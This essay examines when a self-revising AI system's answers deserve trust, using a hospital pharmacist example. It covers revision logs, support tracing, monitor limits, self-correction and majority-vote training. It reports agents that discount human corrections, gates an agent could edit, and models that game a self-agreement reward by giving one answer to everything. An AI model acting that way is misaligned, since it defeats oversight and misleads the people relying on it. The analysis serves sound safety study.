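A system can also lose its openness to correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call a self-modifying agent "teachable" if, after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make, it can still absorb new information from people, including corrections and revised constraints. An agent can run an update procedure without being teachable in this sense. In one example, an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections but gradually gives the corrections less weight, so they change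 it less and less even though it keeps learning and looks competent.

Wang and colleagues have only weak evidence that this happens. They trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and let another continue to more than twice that limit. Accuracy on familiar data hardly differed, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. They then gave both classifiers the same corrections and tested them on further examples. The first improved by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44, but the stated uncertainty in each figure is more than five times the difference. Neither classifier rewrote its own way of learning. The study is a toy illustration, as Wang and colleagues present it.

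The test is still useful because it can reveal a failure to learn from corrections that a test of ordinary accuracy would miss. Suppose the hospital corrects 20 of the system's answers about patients with kidney failure and then asks 50 new questions of the same kind. Before a revision, the corrections raise the system's score from 30 to 42. After the revision, a comparable set of corrections raises it only from 30 to 32. The system may have stored the corrected answers without learning what they had in common.

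Wang and colleagues would accept a change only if it preserves both the agent's performance and its teachability. The gate that enforces this must be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit the gate can let any change through. This is compatible with Demski's view that no part should be immune to correction if the hospital can change the gate and the system cannot. Wang and colleagues also allow a gate that nobody can change, which does conflict with Demski's view. Demski seems right here, since people who design gates make mistakes too.

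### What a legitimate revision needs

A revision needs a good reason, such as the hospital's finding that later studies contradicted far more of the answers that passed the one-trial rule. Stating the reason before testing the new rule lets people agree on which results would count against it.

It also needs a log of each change that records the old rule, the new rule, the date, the reason and who or what made the change. With the log, the pharmacist can match an answer from April to the rule in force when it was given and look up the right success rate. The system must not be able to alter the log.

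The standard used to judge a change must stay fixed while the change is being judged. The hospital could compare the two rules by checking which approved combinations later caused serious bleeding. If the system changed its definition of "serious bleeding" at the same time, the comparison would be meaningless. The hospital can revise that definition next year while keeping something else fixed, as the sailors in Otto Neurath's image rebuild their ship at sea one plank at a time.

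Finally, the new standard needs testing on cases that played no part in choosing it. Suppose the system tries 20 candidate rules on the same 100 cases and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Even if every rule has a true error rate of 10 per cent, there is about a 70 per cent chance that the winner will make five errors or fewer, assuming that the rules' errors are independent. Its measured error rate would then be at most half its true rate, only because the system chose the rule that happened to do best on those cases.

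### Retesting after a revision

Some of the old record is still usable when a criterion changes. Suppose the hospital has kept 1,000 old questions and the documents the system used to answer them. If the hospital runs a copy of the system on these under the new criterion and 60 verdicts change, those 60 need outside checking first.

A verdict counts as right here if it gives the label to an answer that an outside check confirms, or withholds the label from an answer that the check contradicts. In the 940 unchanged cases, the two criteria are right or wrong together, so only the other 60 affect the comparison. In each of those, exactly one criterion is right. If the new one is right in k of them, the old one is right in 60 − k, so the new one gives k − (60 − k) = 2k − 60 more correct verdicts. When k is 45, it gains 30 correct verdicts in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. When k is 30 there is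 no gain, and when k is 20 the new criterion is 2 points worse.

The hospital should also look at whether each change adds or removes the label. Suppose the new criterion adds the label to 50 answers and removes it from 10, and checking shows that 35 of the additions and all 10 removals were right. Accuracy has improved, because 45 of the 60 changes were correct. But the other 15 additions put the label on false answers, while only 10 false answers lost it, so five more false answers are marked "well supported" than before. A hospital worried about serious bleeding could reasonably reject the new criterion.

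Checking the 60 shows which criterion is better on these questions, but not how often the new one is wrong, since both could give the same wrong verdicts on some of the other 940. If nobody has checked those 940, or if pharmacists now ask different questions, the hospital needs a fresh sample.

Suppose a check of 300 fresh cases finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level. When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 cases, the limit is about 1 per cent.

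The "95 per cent" means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, a sample of 300 would be free of errors less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 1 per cent. That chance would also depend on what the hospital knew beforehand. The rule assumes that the sample represents the questions pharmacists actually ask and that the outside check catches every error. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

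Even a perfect result on the 300 would not make it safe to skip the 60. If the criteria disagree as often on fresh questions as on old ones, they will disagree on only about 18 of the 300. Finding no errors in those 18 cases would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 15 per cent on the kind of question that the revision affected.

The count starts again each time the criterion changes. If the hospital can follow up 50 cases a week, it needs six weeks to reach 300. If the system revised its criterion every week, the hospital would never have followed up more than 50 cases under the current version. Finding no errors in 50 cases rules out only error rates above about 6 per cent.

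## Tracing the support for a claim back to observation

When a system has changed too recently to have a useful success rate, the pharmacist can still examine the support for a particular answer. The pharmacist writes down the claim and everything offered in its support, then what supports each of those items, and continues until the trace reaches an observation, an item already listed (a loop), or an item with no support (a gap).

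Suppose the system offers four pieces of support for the pharmacist's more specific claim, that taking both drugs for 30 days causes serious bleeding in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

| Support | What it rests on | Where the trace ends |
|---|---|---|
| A trial in which none of 4,000 patients bled seriously | Doctors' examinations and blood counts | Observation |
| A review article that calls the interaction rare | Another review, which cites this one | Loop |
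| "Low risk", returned by a risk-assessment tool | A language model's output | Gap |
| The label "well supported" | The three items above | Wherever those items end |

Only the trial includes observations of patients. It found no serious bleeding in 4,000 patients, which by the rule of three makes rates above about 0.75 in 1,000 implausible, so the trial could support the claim by itself. But it is the only one of the four apparent supports that remains, so the pharmacist should examine it closely.

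Several people handle a trial's results before the system summarizes them. A doctor examines a patient, a clerk enters the result in a database, a statistician counts the entries and an author writes the paper. At each step, the pharmacist can ask what the next person would have received if a patient had bled. If the trial counted only bleeds that led to hospital admission, a serious bleed treated at a clinic would be missing from the total.

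The trace also needs a branch for any assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. If the trial gave the drugs together for only 7 days, applying its results to 30 days means assuming that the next 23 are no more dangerous. Without evidence for that assumption, its branch ends in a gap, however good the blood counts are.

What counts as an observation depends on the claim. A search that finds no reports, for example, is an observation about the literature but not about patients. A gap in the support for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. "Low risk" may be correct, but so far the pharmacist has no reason to give it weight.

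### A model's opinion stored as an observation

Gaps are easy to miss when software assembles the support. An AI agent often works by calling tools, such as a program that searches a database, and adding whatever they return to the text it works from. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common agent software treats everything a tool returns as an observation. They divide tools into three classes:

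- Observers return the state of something outside the system, as a sensor or a database query does.
- Computations transform observations by fixed rules, as when a program sorts or filters them.
- Generators produce new statements, as a language model does.

In their scheme, the output of an observer or a computation can serve as an observation, but the output of a generator cannot.

Their main case is an agent with a tool called "risk expert". The agent is a language model that receives a task and calls the tool, which passes the task to another language model with an instruction to assess the risk. That model returns some text, such as "High risk". The software adds this text to the agent's working material as a tool result, just as it would add a sensor reading, even though the text is only another model's assessment and nobody has measured anything. The agent then recommends an action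 based on it.

Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. In their account, a statement's support consists of observations and the rules of inference that connect them to it. A step adds support only if it introduces a new observation or a new validated rule. Laundering occurs when a weakly supported statement passes through an interface and the system treats the result as strongly supported without any such step. In another of their examples, a tool returns "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin" as a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65. The system drops the confidence value and stores the hypothesis as an observation that it may assert outright.

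Sorting tools into classes is not quite enough, because the pharmacist also needs to know where each piece of returned information came from. Database queries count as observers, but if a hospital database contains notes that a language model drafted, a query can return a sentence that nobody observed to be true. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the route by which information arrives doesn't justify it, and this applies to databases too.

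### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar also present a theorem, according to which circular support is inevitable under three assumptions:

1. The agent's statements and the tools' outputs all belong to one set of propositions, P, and the software treats them as interchangeable.
2. The software accepts a tool's output as an observation, whatever kind of tool it is.
3. The software decides whether to assert each proposition, assert it conditionally or refuse to assert it, and outputs from language models can influence that decision.

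Suppose the agent produces the proposition p₁, "A and B are safe together." A tool passes p₁ to another language model and returns that model's response, p₂. The software accepts tool outputs as observations, so p₂ counts as one. Because model outputs can influence what the system asserts, p₂ also helps determine the status of p₁. Both propositions belong to P and came from language models, so the kind of process that produced p₁ has also helped to license it. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that using a more capable model in the tool would not remove the problem, because the problem lies in how the software classifies outputs.

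The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the software treats all tool outputs alike, and Romanchuk and Bondar accept that it depends on this assumption. If the software labels each tool by class and does not count generators' outputs as observations, the proof no longer works. They illustrate the design with short programs and do not measure how many deployed systems use it.

Even under these assumptions, I think "circular" is too strong. The proof shows that p₁ and p₂ are the same kind of thing, but not that p₂ depends on p₁ being true. A second radiologist's reading of a scan is an opinion, like the first, but it is a useful check if the second radiologist would often notice the first one's mistakes. Similarly, the model behind the tool could return "dangerous" and lead the agent to withdraw p₁. The support would be circular if that model returned "safe" merely because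 the agent had already asserted p₁. Finding out whether this happens requires studying how the two models behave.

A reliabilist can also point out that a generator's outputs provide evidence when its error rates have been measured. Suppose the hospital knows the effects of 1,000 drug combinations from following up patients, and tests the risk tool on them.

| Combination | "High risk" | "Low risk" | Total |
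|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Before using the tool, the hospital would give a combination from this group a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. When the tool returns "low risk", the chance falls to 20 in 830, or about 2.4 per cent. When it returns "high risk", the chance rises to 80 in 170, or about 47 per cent. The tool observes nothing, but its output is informative. But a 2.4 per cent chance of danger is too high for the pharmacist to claim to know that the combination is safe.

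After this test, the support for "low risk" can now be traced through the tool's error rates to the patients whom the hospital followed up. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend that software rate every generator's output as weakly supported, which would give a tested tool the same rating as an untested one. It would be better to record that a particular version of the tool returned "low risk", along with that version's error rates. The output was mistakenly stored as an observation about the drugs, when it is an observation about the tool.

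Their warning does hold for untested tools. A stronger model may produce more coherent arguments and may well make fewer errors, but the hospital can't tell how many fewer from the quality of the arguments.

### When the same record fits both answers

Sometimes a system's files do not contain enough information to answer a question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a result about monitors, which are programs or procedures that check a system by reading its internal record. This record is everything the system can read, including its inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs. Their Proposition 1 is about whether a system has drifted from its goal, but the reasoning applies to any fact that the record does not settle.

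Let σ be the internal record, and let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose σ can be the same in two situations, but Y is 1 in one and 0 in the other. A monitor M that reads only σ gives the same verdict, M(σ), in both. That verdict cannot equal both 1 and 0, so M is wrong in one of the situations. Adding monitors or using a more capable one doesn't help if they also read only σ, because the proof doesn't depend on how M reaches its verdict.

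Information from outside the record, which we call Z, can help. Li and colleagues show that a correct yes-or-no verdict based on σ and Z exists exactly when no two possible situations have the same σ and Z but different Y. They call the point where such information enters an "anchor".

Their example is an entry in a paper's bibliography. An entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year could refer to a real paper or to one that doesn't exist. The text looks the same either way, so a reader has to search the literature to find out.

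*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, reports a search of this kind. The team scanned about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references. They could check the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. For each one, their software retrieved the PubMed record and compared it with the reference printed in the citing paper. The software filtered out mismatches caused by formatting problems, then searched four databases for the remaining mismatched references. If none of the databases listed a reference, the team classified it as fabricated.

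Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Appearance was a poor guide to whether a reference was real. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgical paper in which 60 per cent of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The fabricated references all matched the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Topaz and colleagues, by contrast, describe a reference whose title was oddly shortened but which probably refers to a real paper about depression and anxiety.

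The audit is also a good test of the rule against generators, because one of its filters was a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which separated likely fabrications from formatting discrepancies. Database searches came next, and three reviewers then judged a sample of 500 entries. From their judgments, the team estimated that 91 per cent of the references the whole process classified as fabricated really were. If that rate holds throughout, about 3,700 of the 4,046 are fabrications. The language model's output is usable here because people measured the errors of the process that included it.

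The team could not tell from the reviewers' sample how many fabrications the process missed, and it did not check the 23 per cent of references without a PubMed identifier. It also could not determine from the audit how the fabrications arose. Possible causes include careless use of AI writing tools, deliberate misconduct and companies that sell fraudulent papers.

After confirming that a cited paper exists, the pharmacist still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim. Finding the same reference in several places adds little if it was copied from one to another. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, some of the fabricated references had already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that inform patient care. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4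 per cent of the affected papers at the time of the audit, so the lack of a retraction is little reassurance.

### What probability can add

Proposition 1 is about yes-or-no verdicts that must be right in every possible situation, so it doesn't rule out a monitor that is right nearly all the time. If we take the audit's count at face value, about 1 in 24,000 of the checked references was fabricated. A monitor that called every reference real would have been right more than 99.99 per cent of the time and caught no fabrications.

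A monitor could also give a probability instead of a verdict. If 1 in 24,000 entries that look a certain way is fabricated, "a 1 in 24,000 chance" is a reasonable estimate for every such entry, including the one that turns out to be fabricated. The estimate may be enough for the pharmacist to make a minor decision. But it doesn't settle whether this particular paper exists, so the pharmacist would still need to search for the paper before claiming to know that.

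The estimate also depends on where the entry came from. *AI-assisted peer review* reports that, in a study by Walters and Wilder of 636 references from literature reviews written by ChatGPT, 55 per cent of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18 per cent of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. These rates should not be applied to current systems, especially ones that search for a paper before citing it. But the same entry would have deserved far more suspicion in one of GPT-4's reviews than in a published paper. Knowing who or what wrote an entry is therefore also outside information, although it doesn't settle whether the paper exists.

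The proposition also requires that both situations be really possible, which Li and colleagues say has to be established for each case. Suppose a journal's software accepts only entries that it has just retrieved from PubMed. If the software works and PubMed lists only real papers, an entry for a nonexistent paper cannot appear, so the entry is enough to show that the paper exists. The proposition also doesn't apply to claims about the record itself, such as how many references a paper has, which anyone can check by counting them in the paper.

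Li and colleagues then argue that AI systems serving human purposes will always need human judgment, because people or institutions must authorize a system's goals. Proposition 1 doesn't show that human judgment is needed, since a program can retrieve the missing information from a database. They also derive a formula for how far apart checks on a long task can be, which matters once someone has found a check worth making.

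### A gauge that confirms itself

An apparent test can also be circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes on that basis that the tank is full. She combines this belief with her observation of the gauge into "On this occasion, the gauge reads 'full' and the tank is full." She does the same for other readings on other days. After a long run of apparent successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

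Roxanne has not tested the gauge, because her only information about the tank came from the gauge. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Vogel used it as an objection to reliabilism, under which every step seems justified. Her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, so on that view her beliefs about the readings and the tank are justified, and generalizing from many cases is a reliable way to reason.

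Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that this fault can arise without a generalization. If Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could use the same reasoning to conclude from a single reading that it was always right.

Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory, reliabilist or not, on which a source can give a person knowledge before the person knows the source is reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* presents his version with coloured cards. Someone sees a card that looks red, concludes that it is red, and then infers that it is the way it looks. After repeating this with many cards, the person concludes that their colour vision is reliable.

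One remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this leads to the ancient problem of the criterion. To know that a source is reliable, we need to know that some of the information it provides is true, and for that we need a source that we already know to be reliable. A less drastic remedy is to restrict the reasoning. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions would be enough to protect reliabilism from the objection.

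The pharmacist can recognize bootstrapping without choosing between these remedies. Suppose the system marks 1,000 of its earlier answers against those same stored answers. It will score 1,000 out of 1,000 whether 980 of the answers are true or only 680. Asking the questions again and comparing the new answers with the old ones is a different procedure, because the answers might disagree.

### The same problem for human perception

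Some people object to using a machine's own outputs as evidence that it is reliable. William Alston's argument in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) raises much the same problem for human perception. In his example, someone sees a goldfinch outside a kitchen window. Another person can check by looking, but that relies on perception too. So does using a camera, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Alston even imagines a science of ecology advanced enough to deduce where the goldfinch must be, but its laws and data would still come from what people had observed.

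Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from that source. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic. Suppose someone checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97 per cent are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. They used perception to check the beliefs, and would eventually have to appeal to its reliability to defend their finding. The argument is circular in a different way from "p, therefore p", because its conclusion isn't one of its premises.

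Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. This requires that people can be justified in believing what they see without first being justified in believing that their eyesight is reliable. The argument cannot persuade anyone who seriously doubts perception, because that person would doubt its premises too.

This defence of perception isn't enough to justify trusting an AI system on the same terms, because a crystal-ball gazer could use it too, as Alston himself saw. In a later passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he grants that if crystal balls are reliable, their track record can be used to show it in the same circular way. The defence therefore doesn't help the pharmacist separate sources that deserve trust from those that don't.

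A language model is also not a basic source in Alston's sense, because its reliability can be checked without relying on the model itself. The hospital can easily do this by comparing the model's answers about drugs with patients' blood counts. That comparison relies on perception, but so does reading the model's answers, and nobody can avoid relying on perception.

Perception also differs from Roxanne's procedure in that checking it can reveal errors. A straight stick half in water looks bent but feels straight, and people can observe that a prediction based on their earlier observations has failed. These checks are circular in Alston's sense, but any of them could count against perception.

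Titelbaum builds an account of bootstrapping on this idea. If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either. He calls an investigation of a claim p "no-lose" when three conditions hold:

- The person does not yet have justification for believing p.
- The person knows in advance that the investigation will not provide justification for believing that p is false.
- The person knows in advance that, if p is true, the investigation will provide justification for believing it.

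He argues that, apart from a few odd cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows this. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester's stories happen to be true, but the king has learned nothing, since he would have heard equally convincing stories if the jester had no conquests. Roxanne's procedure has the same defect if she understands in advance how it will turn out. She could do better by lowering a dipstick into the tank, because it might come up dry when the gauge reads "full".

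The possibility of failure is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a reviewing program rejects 10 per cent of answers at random. Any answer can fail, but true and false answers pass equally often, so passing means nothing. What matters is the ratio

P(pass | the claim is true) / P(pass | the claim is false).

Passing the check multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio. For the random reviewer, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so the odds don't change. Suppose a literature search finds 98 per cent of real papers and mistakenly matches 2 per cent of invented ones to something real. The ratio is then 0.98/0.02, so a successful search multiplies the odds that the cited paper exists by 49.

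## Weighing a system's agreement with itself

A pharmacist who can't trace an answer to its source can at least ask the system the same question five times. If it answers "safe" every time, that agreement can be evidence for the answer because, unlike Roxanne's procedure with her fuel gauge, this test could have counted against the system. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the system repeats the same answer when it is wrong.

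### How much agreement adds

Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right when at least three of them are right, which has probability

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942.

If five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94.2 per cent of the time. If the judges share every error, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge.

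The gap is wider when the judges are unanimous. Suppose they are equally good at recognizing safe and dangerous combinations, and the odds of safety start even. Five independent answers of "safe" multiply those odds by (0.8/0.2)⁵, or 1,024, which gives a 99.9 per cent probability of safety. If the judges share every error, the odds rise only fourfold, to a probability of 80 per cent. The pharmacist can't tell from the five answers alone which probability applies.

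Five answers from one language model all come from the same weights, so they are not like five independent judges. They can differ because the software picks each piece of text partly at random from those the model rates as likely. Suppose the model is right 98 per cent of the time on 70 of every 100 questions and 38 per cent of the time on the other 30. A single answer is right 80 per cent of the time on average, a majority of five 78.5 per cent, and a majority of several hundred about 70 per cent. Voting lowers accuracy here because, on the 30 questions the model usually gets wrong, the majority of a large number of answers is almost certain to be wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that correct answers are not always the most frequent, especially on complex reasoning tasks.

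The hospital can measure how often the system is right when it agrees with itself. Of the 100 unusual questions the hospital followed up, the system got 68 right and 32 wrong. Suppose the hospital asks each question five times, and the system repeats its original answer every time on 51 of the 68 it got right and 9 of the 32 it got wrong. When the system agrees with itself, it is then right in 51 cases out of 60, or 85 per cent. That improves on 68 per cent but is still far below 99.9 per cent.

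Rewording the question or asking a different model can expose some errors that repeating the same question would miss, but not an error that both models learned from the same widely copied review.

### Asking a model to check its own work

The pharmacist could also ask the system to review its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having models answer a question, criticize the answer, and then use the criticism to answer again. In the main version, the models received no outside information. In another, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as a model got a question right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

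| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Correct answers account for much of the high scores in the last column. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the other four whenever it was wrong, two guesses would have raised its score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent. Its actual score was 89.7 per cent, 1.8 points higher.

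Without that help, reviewing answers never raised accuracy in these tests. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a mathematics problem, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so some of the smaller drops may be due to chance.

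Three copies of a GPT-3.5 model also debated each problem. After two rounds, which took nine responses in total, the copies were right 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 88.2 per cent for a simple vote among nine separate responses.

These models are now several generations old, and later findings are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains with and without outside resources, though the gains were steadier with them. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes unaided self-feedback as brittle and mostly useful for large models that already reason well. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models and found that accuracy fell at some point as self-correction grew longer.

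The type of task seems to explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues find that unaided review keeps some value when a model can compare its answer with an explicit requirement, such as a word limit, but is less useful for open-ended reasoning. They also describe a study of literary translation in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. A pharmacist could easily mistake such improvements in wording for a better-supported answer. Almost all the new systems in Chen and colleagues' survey tie self-criticism to an outside signal, such as the result of running a program.

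An answer can also stop changing without being right. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that repeated self-correction consistently converges, and attributes this to falling uncertainty in the model. But a model can become more certain of a false answer too, so the pharmacist still needs to know how often settled answers are right.

### Training on the majority answer

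Developers can also use a model's agreement with itself to change its weights. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their method test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without showing it the correct answers. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model generates 64 answers.
2. A program finds the most common final answer and treats it as correct.
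3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it does not.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely.

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to the pharmacist's question, 10 "safe" and 6 "dangerous". The average reward is 10/16, or 0.625. In a common version of the last step, training pushes each response up or down according to its reward minus this average. Each "safe" response gets +0.375 and each "dangerous" one gets −0.625, so the model will probably answer "safe" more often next time. Training would push it the same way even if the drugs were in fact dangerous. If all 16 answers had agreed, every difference would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

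This works surprisingly well. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent correct, or from about 4 problems to 12. Its average over three mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test rose from 31.1 to 54.9 per cent, although its science score fell from 29.1 to 27.7. Zuo and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure these results. Most of the other models they tried also improved. But a vote is of little use to a model that almost never finds the right answer, and Mistral-Nemo, which began at 0.8 per cent on the competition problems, fell to zero.

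### When agreement becomes the goal

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 mathematics problems and tested it on others. At first the model improved about as fast as a copy trained with correct answers. After roughly 400 to 600 training steps, its accuracy peaked and then fell sharply, while the copy kept improving.

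Meanwhile, the model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly rose. Shafayat and colleagues read its responses and found nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question. A model that gives one answer to everything always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward, and learning to do that may be easier than learning mathematics.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a model doing this on science problems. One problem asked for the amount of sucrose needed to make a certain solution in 100 grams of water. The model's reasoning correctly reached 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven against friction, and the model again reached the correct formula but answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other responses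 also ended in 0. When every response agrees, the vote gives the model no incentive to correct a wrong answer.

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. They proposed rewarding responses whose intermediate steps consistently point to their own final answer, which should penalize reasoning that reaches 68.4 and then reports 0. This is a better kind of internal agreement, but it does not replace checking, because a model can also reason consistently from a false premise to a false conclusion.

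Rahman and colleagues found that only models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting. One of the other models improved for a while on science problems, then collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model that had failed did improve when they trained it on worked solutions before using the vote, and further training on mathematical text made the improvement larger. The usefulness of a vote therefore depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

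Several measures can delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues stopped training near the peak by testing the model on 1 per cent of the problems, about 174, whose answers they knew. They also had success without using correct answers, either by taking the votes from a fixed copy of the original model or by training only on problems where the original model mostly agreed with itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes with each round, and uses outside tools to verify answers before rewarding them.

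A developer may notice a collapse this extreme without knowing any correct answers, because the reward jumps suddenly and the system gives identical answers to unrelated questions. A gradual drift towards one plausible mistake would be much harder to notice.

### How wrong votes can cancel

After training on agreement, Zuo and colleagues' models were more accurate than their own initial majority votes, even though a vote only returns the answer that a model already gives most often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Training combines the adjustments from a batch of questions into a single change to the weights, so a wrong vote does lasting damage only if other wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

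Their measurements suggest that a question's own adjustment has little effect on the model's answer to it. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, that adjustment accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's responses to the question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions, but a first-order estimate indicates that the combined change still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

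Wilson and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives the conditions under which the errors cancel. It compares the change that majority votes produce with the change that reference answers would have produced. Misdirection, R, is the length of the part of the vote-based change that lies at right angles to the reference-based one, as a fraction of the reference-based change's length. Let B be the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with a wrong majority answer. Let s_e be the typical size of the off-course adjustment from a wrong vote, and s_g the typical size of an adjustment from a reference answer. The alignments ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far the adjustments of each kind share a direction, with 0 meaning that they share none. Then

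R² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

If the errors share no direction, ρ_e is 0 and R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however common the errors are. If they do share one, R approaches a floor of

ε (s_e/s_g) √(ρ_e/ρ_g),

and no batch is large enough to remove it. The reason is that adjustments with a common direction add up in proportion to their number, while unrelated ones partly cancel and grow only with its square root.

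Suppose 30 per cent of the votes are wrong, the two kinds of adjustment are equal in size, and ρ_g is 0.02. If ρ_e is 0.045, the floor is 0.3 × √(0.045/0.02) = 0.45. If the vote-based change is otherwise at full strength, it then points about 24 degrees away from the correct direction. If ρ_e is 0, the floor is zero.

| Questions in the batch | R when errors share no direction | R when error alignment is 0.045 |
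|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.45 |

The two cases are hard to tell apart with 16 questions but differ by a factor of more than ten with 10,000, although the share of wrong votes is the same.

To find out which case applies to real models, Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of vote-based and reference-based changes in five models. They used the cosine between two changes, which is 1 when the changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Even two reference-based changes differ if they come from different questions, so they split the questions into halves and used the agreement between those halves as a benchmark. They then estimated what the cosine between vote-based and reference-based changes would be in a very large batch.

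| Model | Reference against reference | Vote against reference | Estimate for a very large batch (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

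A true cosine cannot exceed 1, but an estimate can because of sampling error. All five estimates are consistent with the votes and the reference answers pointing the same way, but the intervals for the Llama models are wide. A cosine of 0.921 would mean an angle of about 23 degrees.

Another test separated how common errors are from whether they are shared. Using responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards at random. The estimated cosine stayed at about 1 when they reversed 5, 10 or 20 per cent. At 30 per cent the estimate was 1.036, but the data were too noisy to give an interval. Random reversals do weaken the signal, and with 30 per cent reversed, the expected change keeps its direction but shrinks to 40 per cent of its size.

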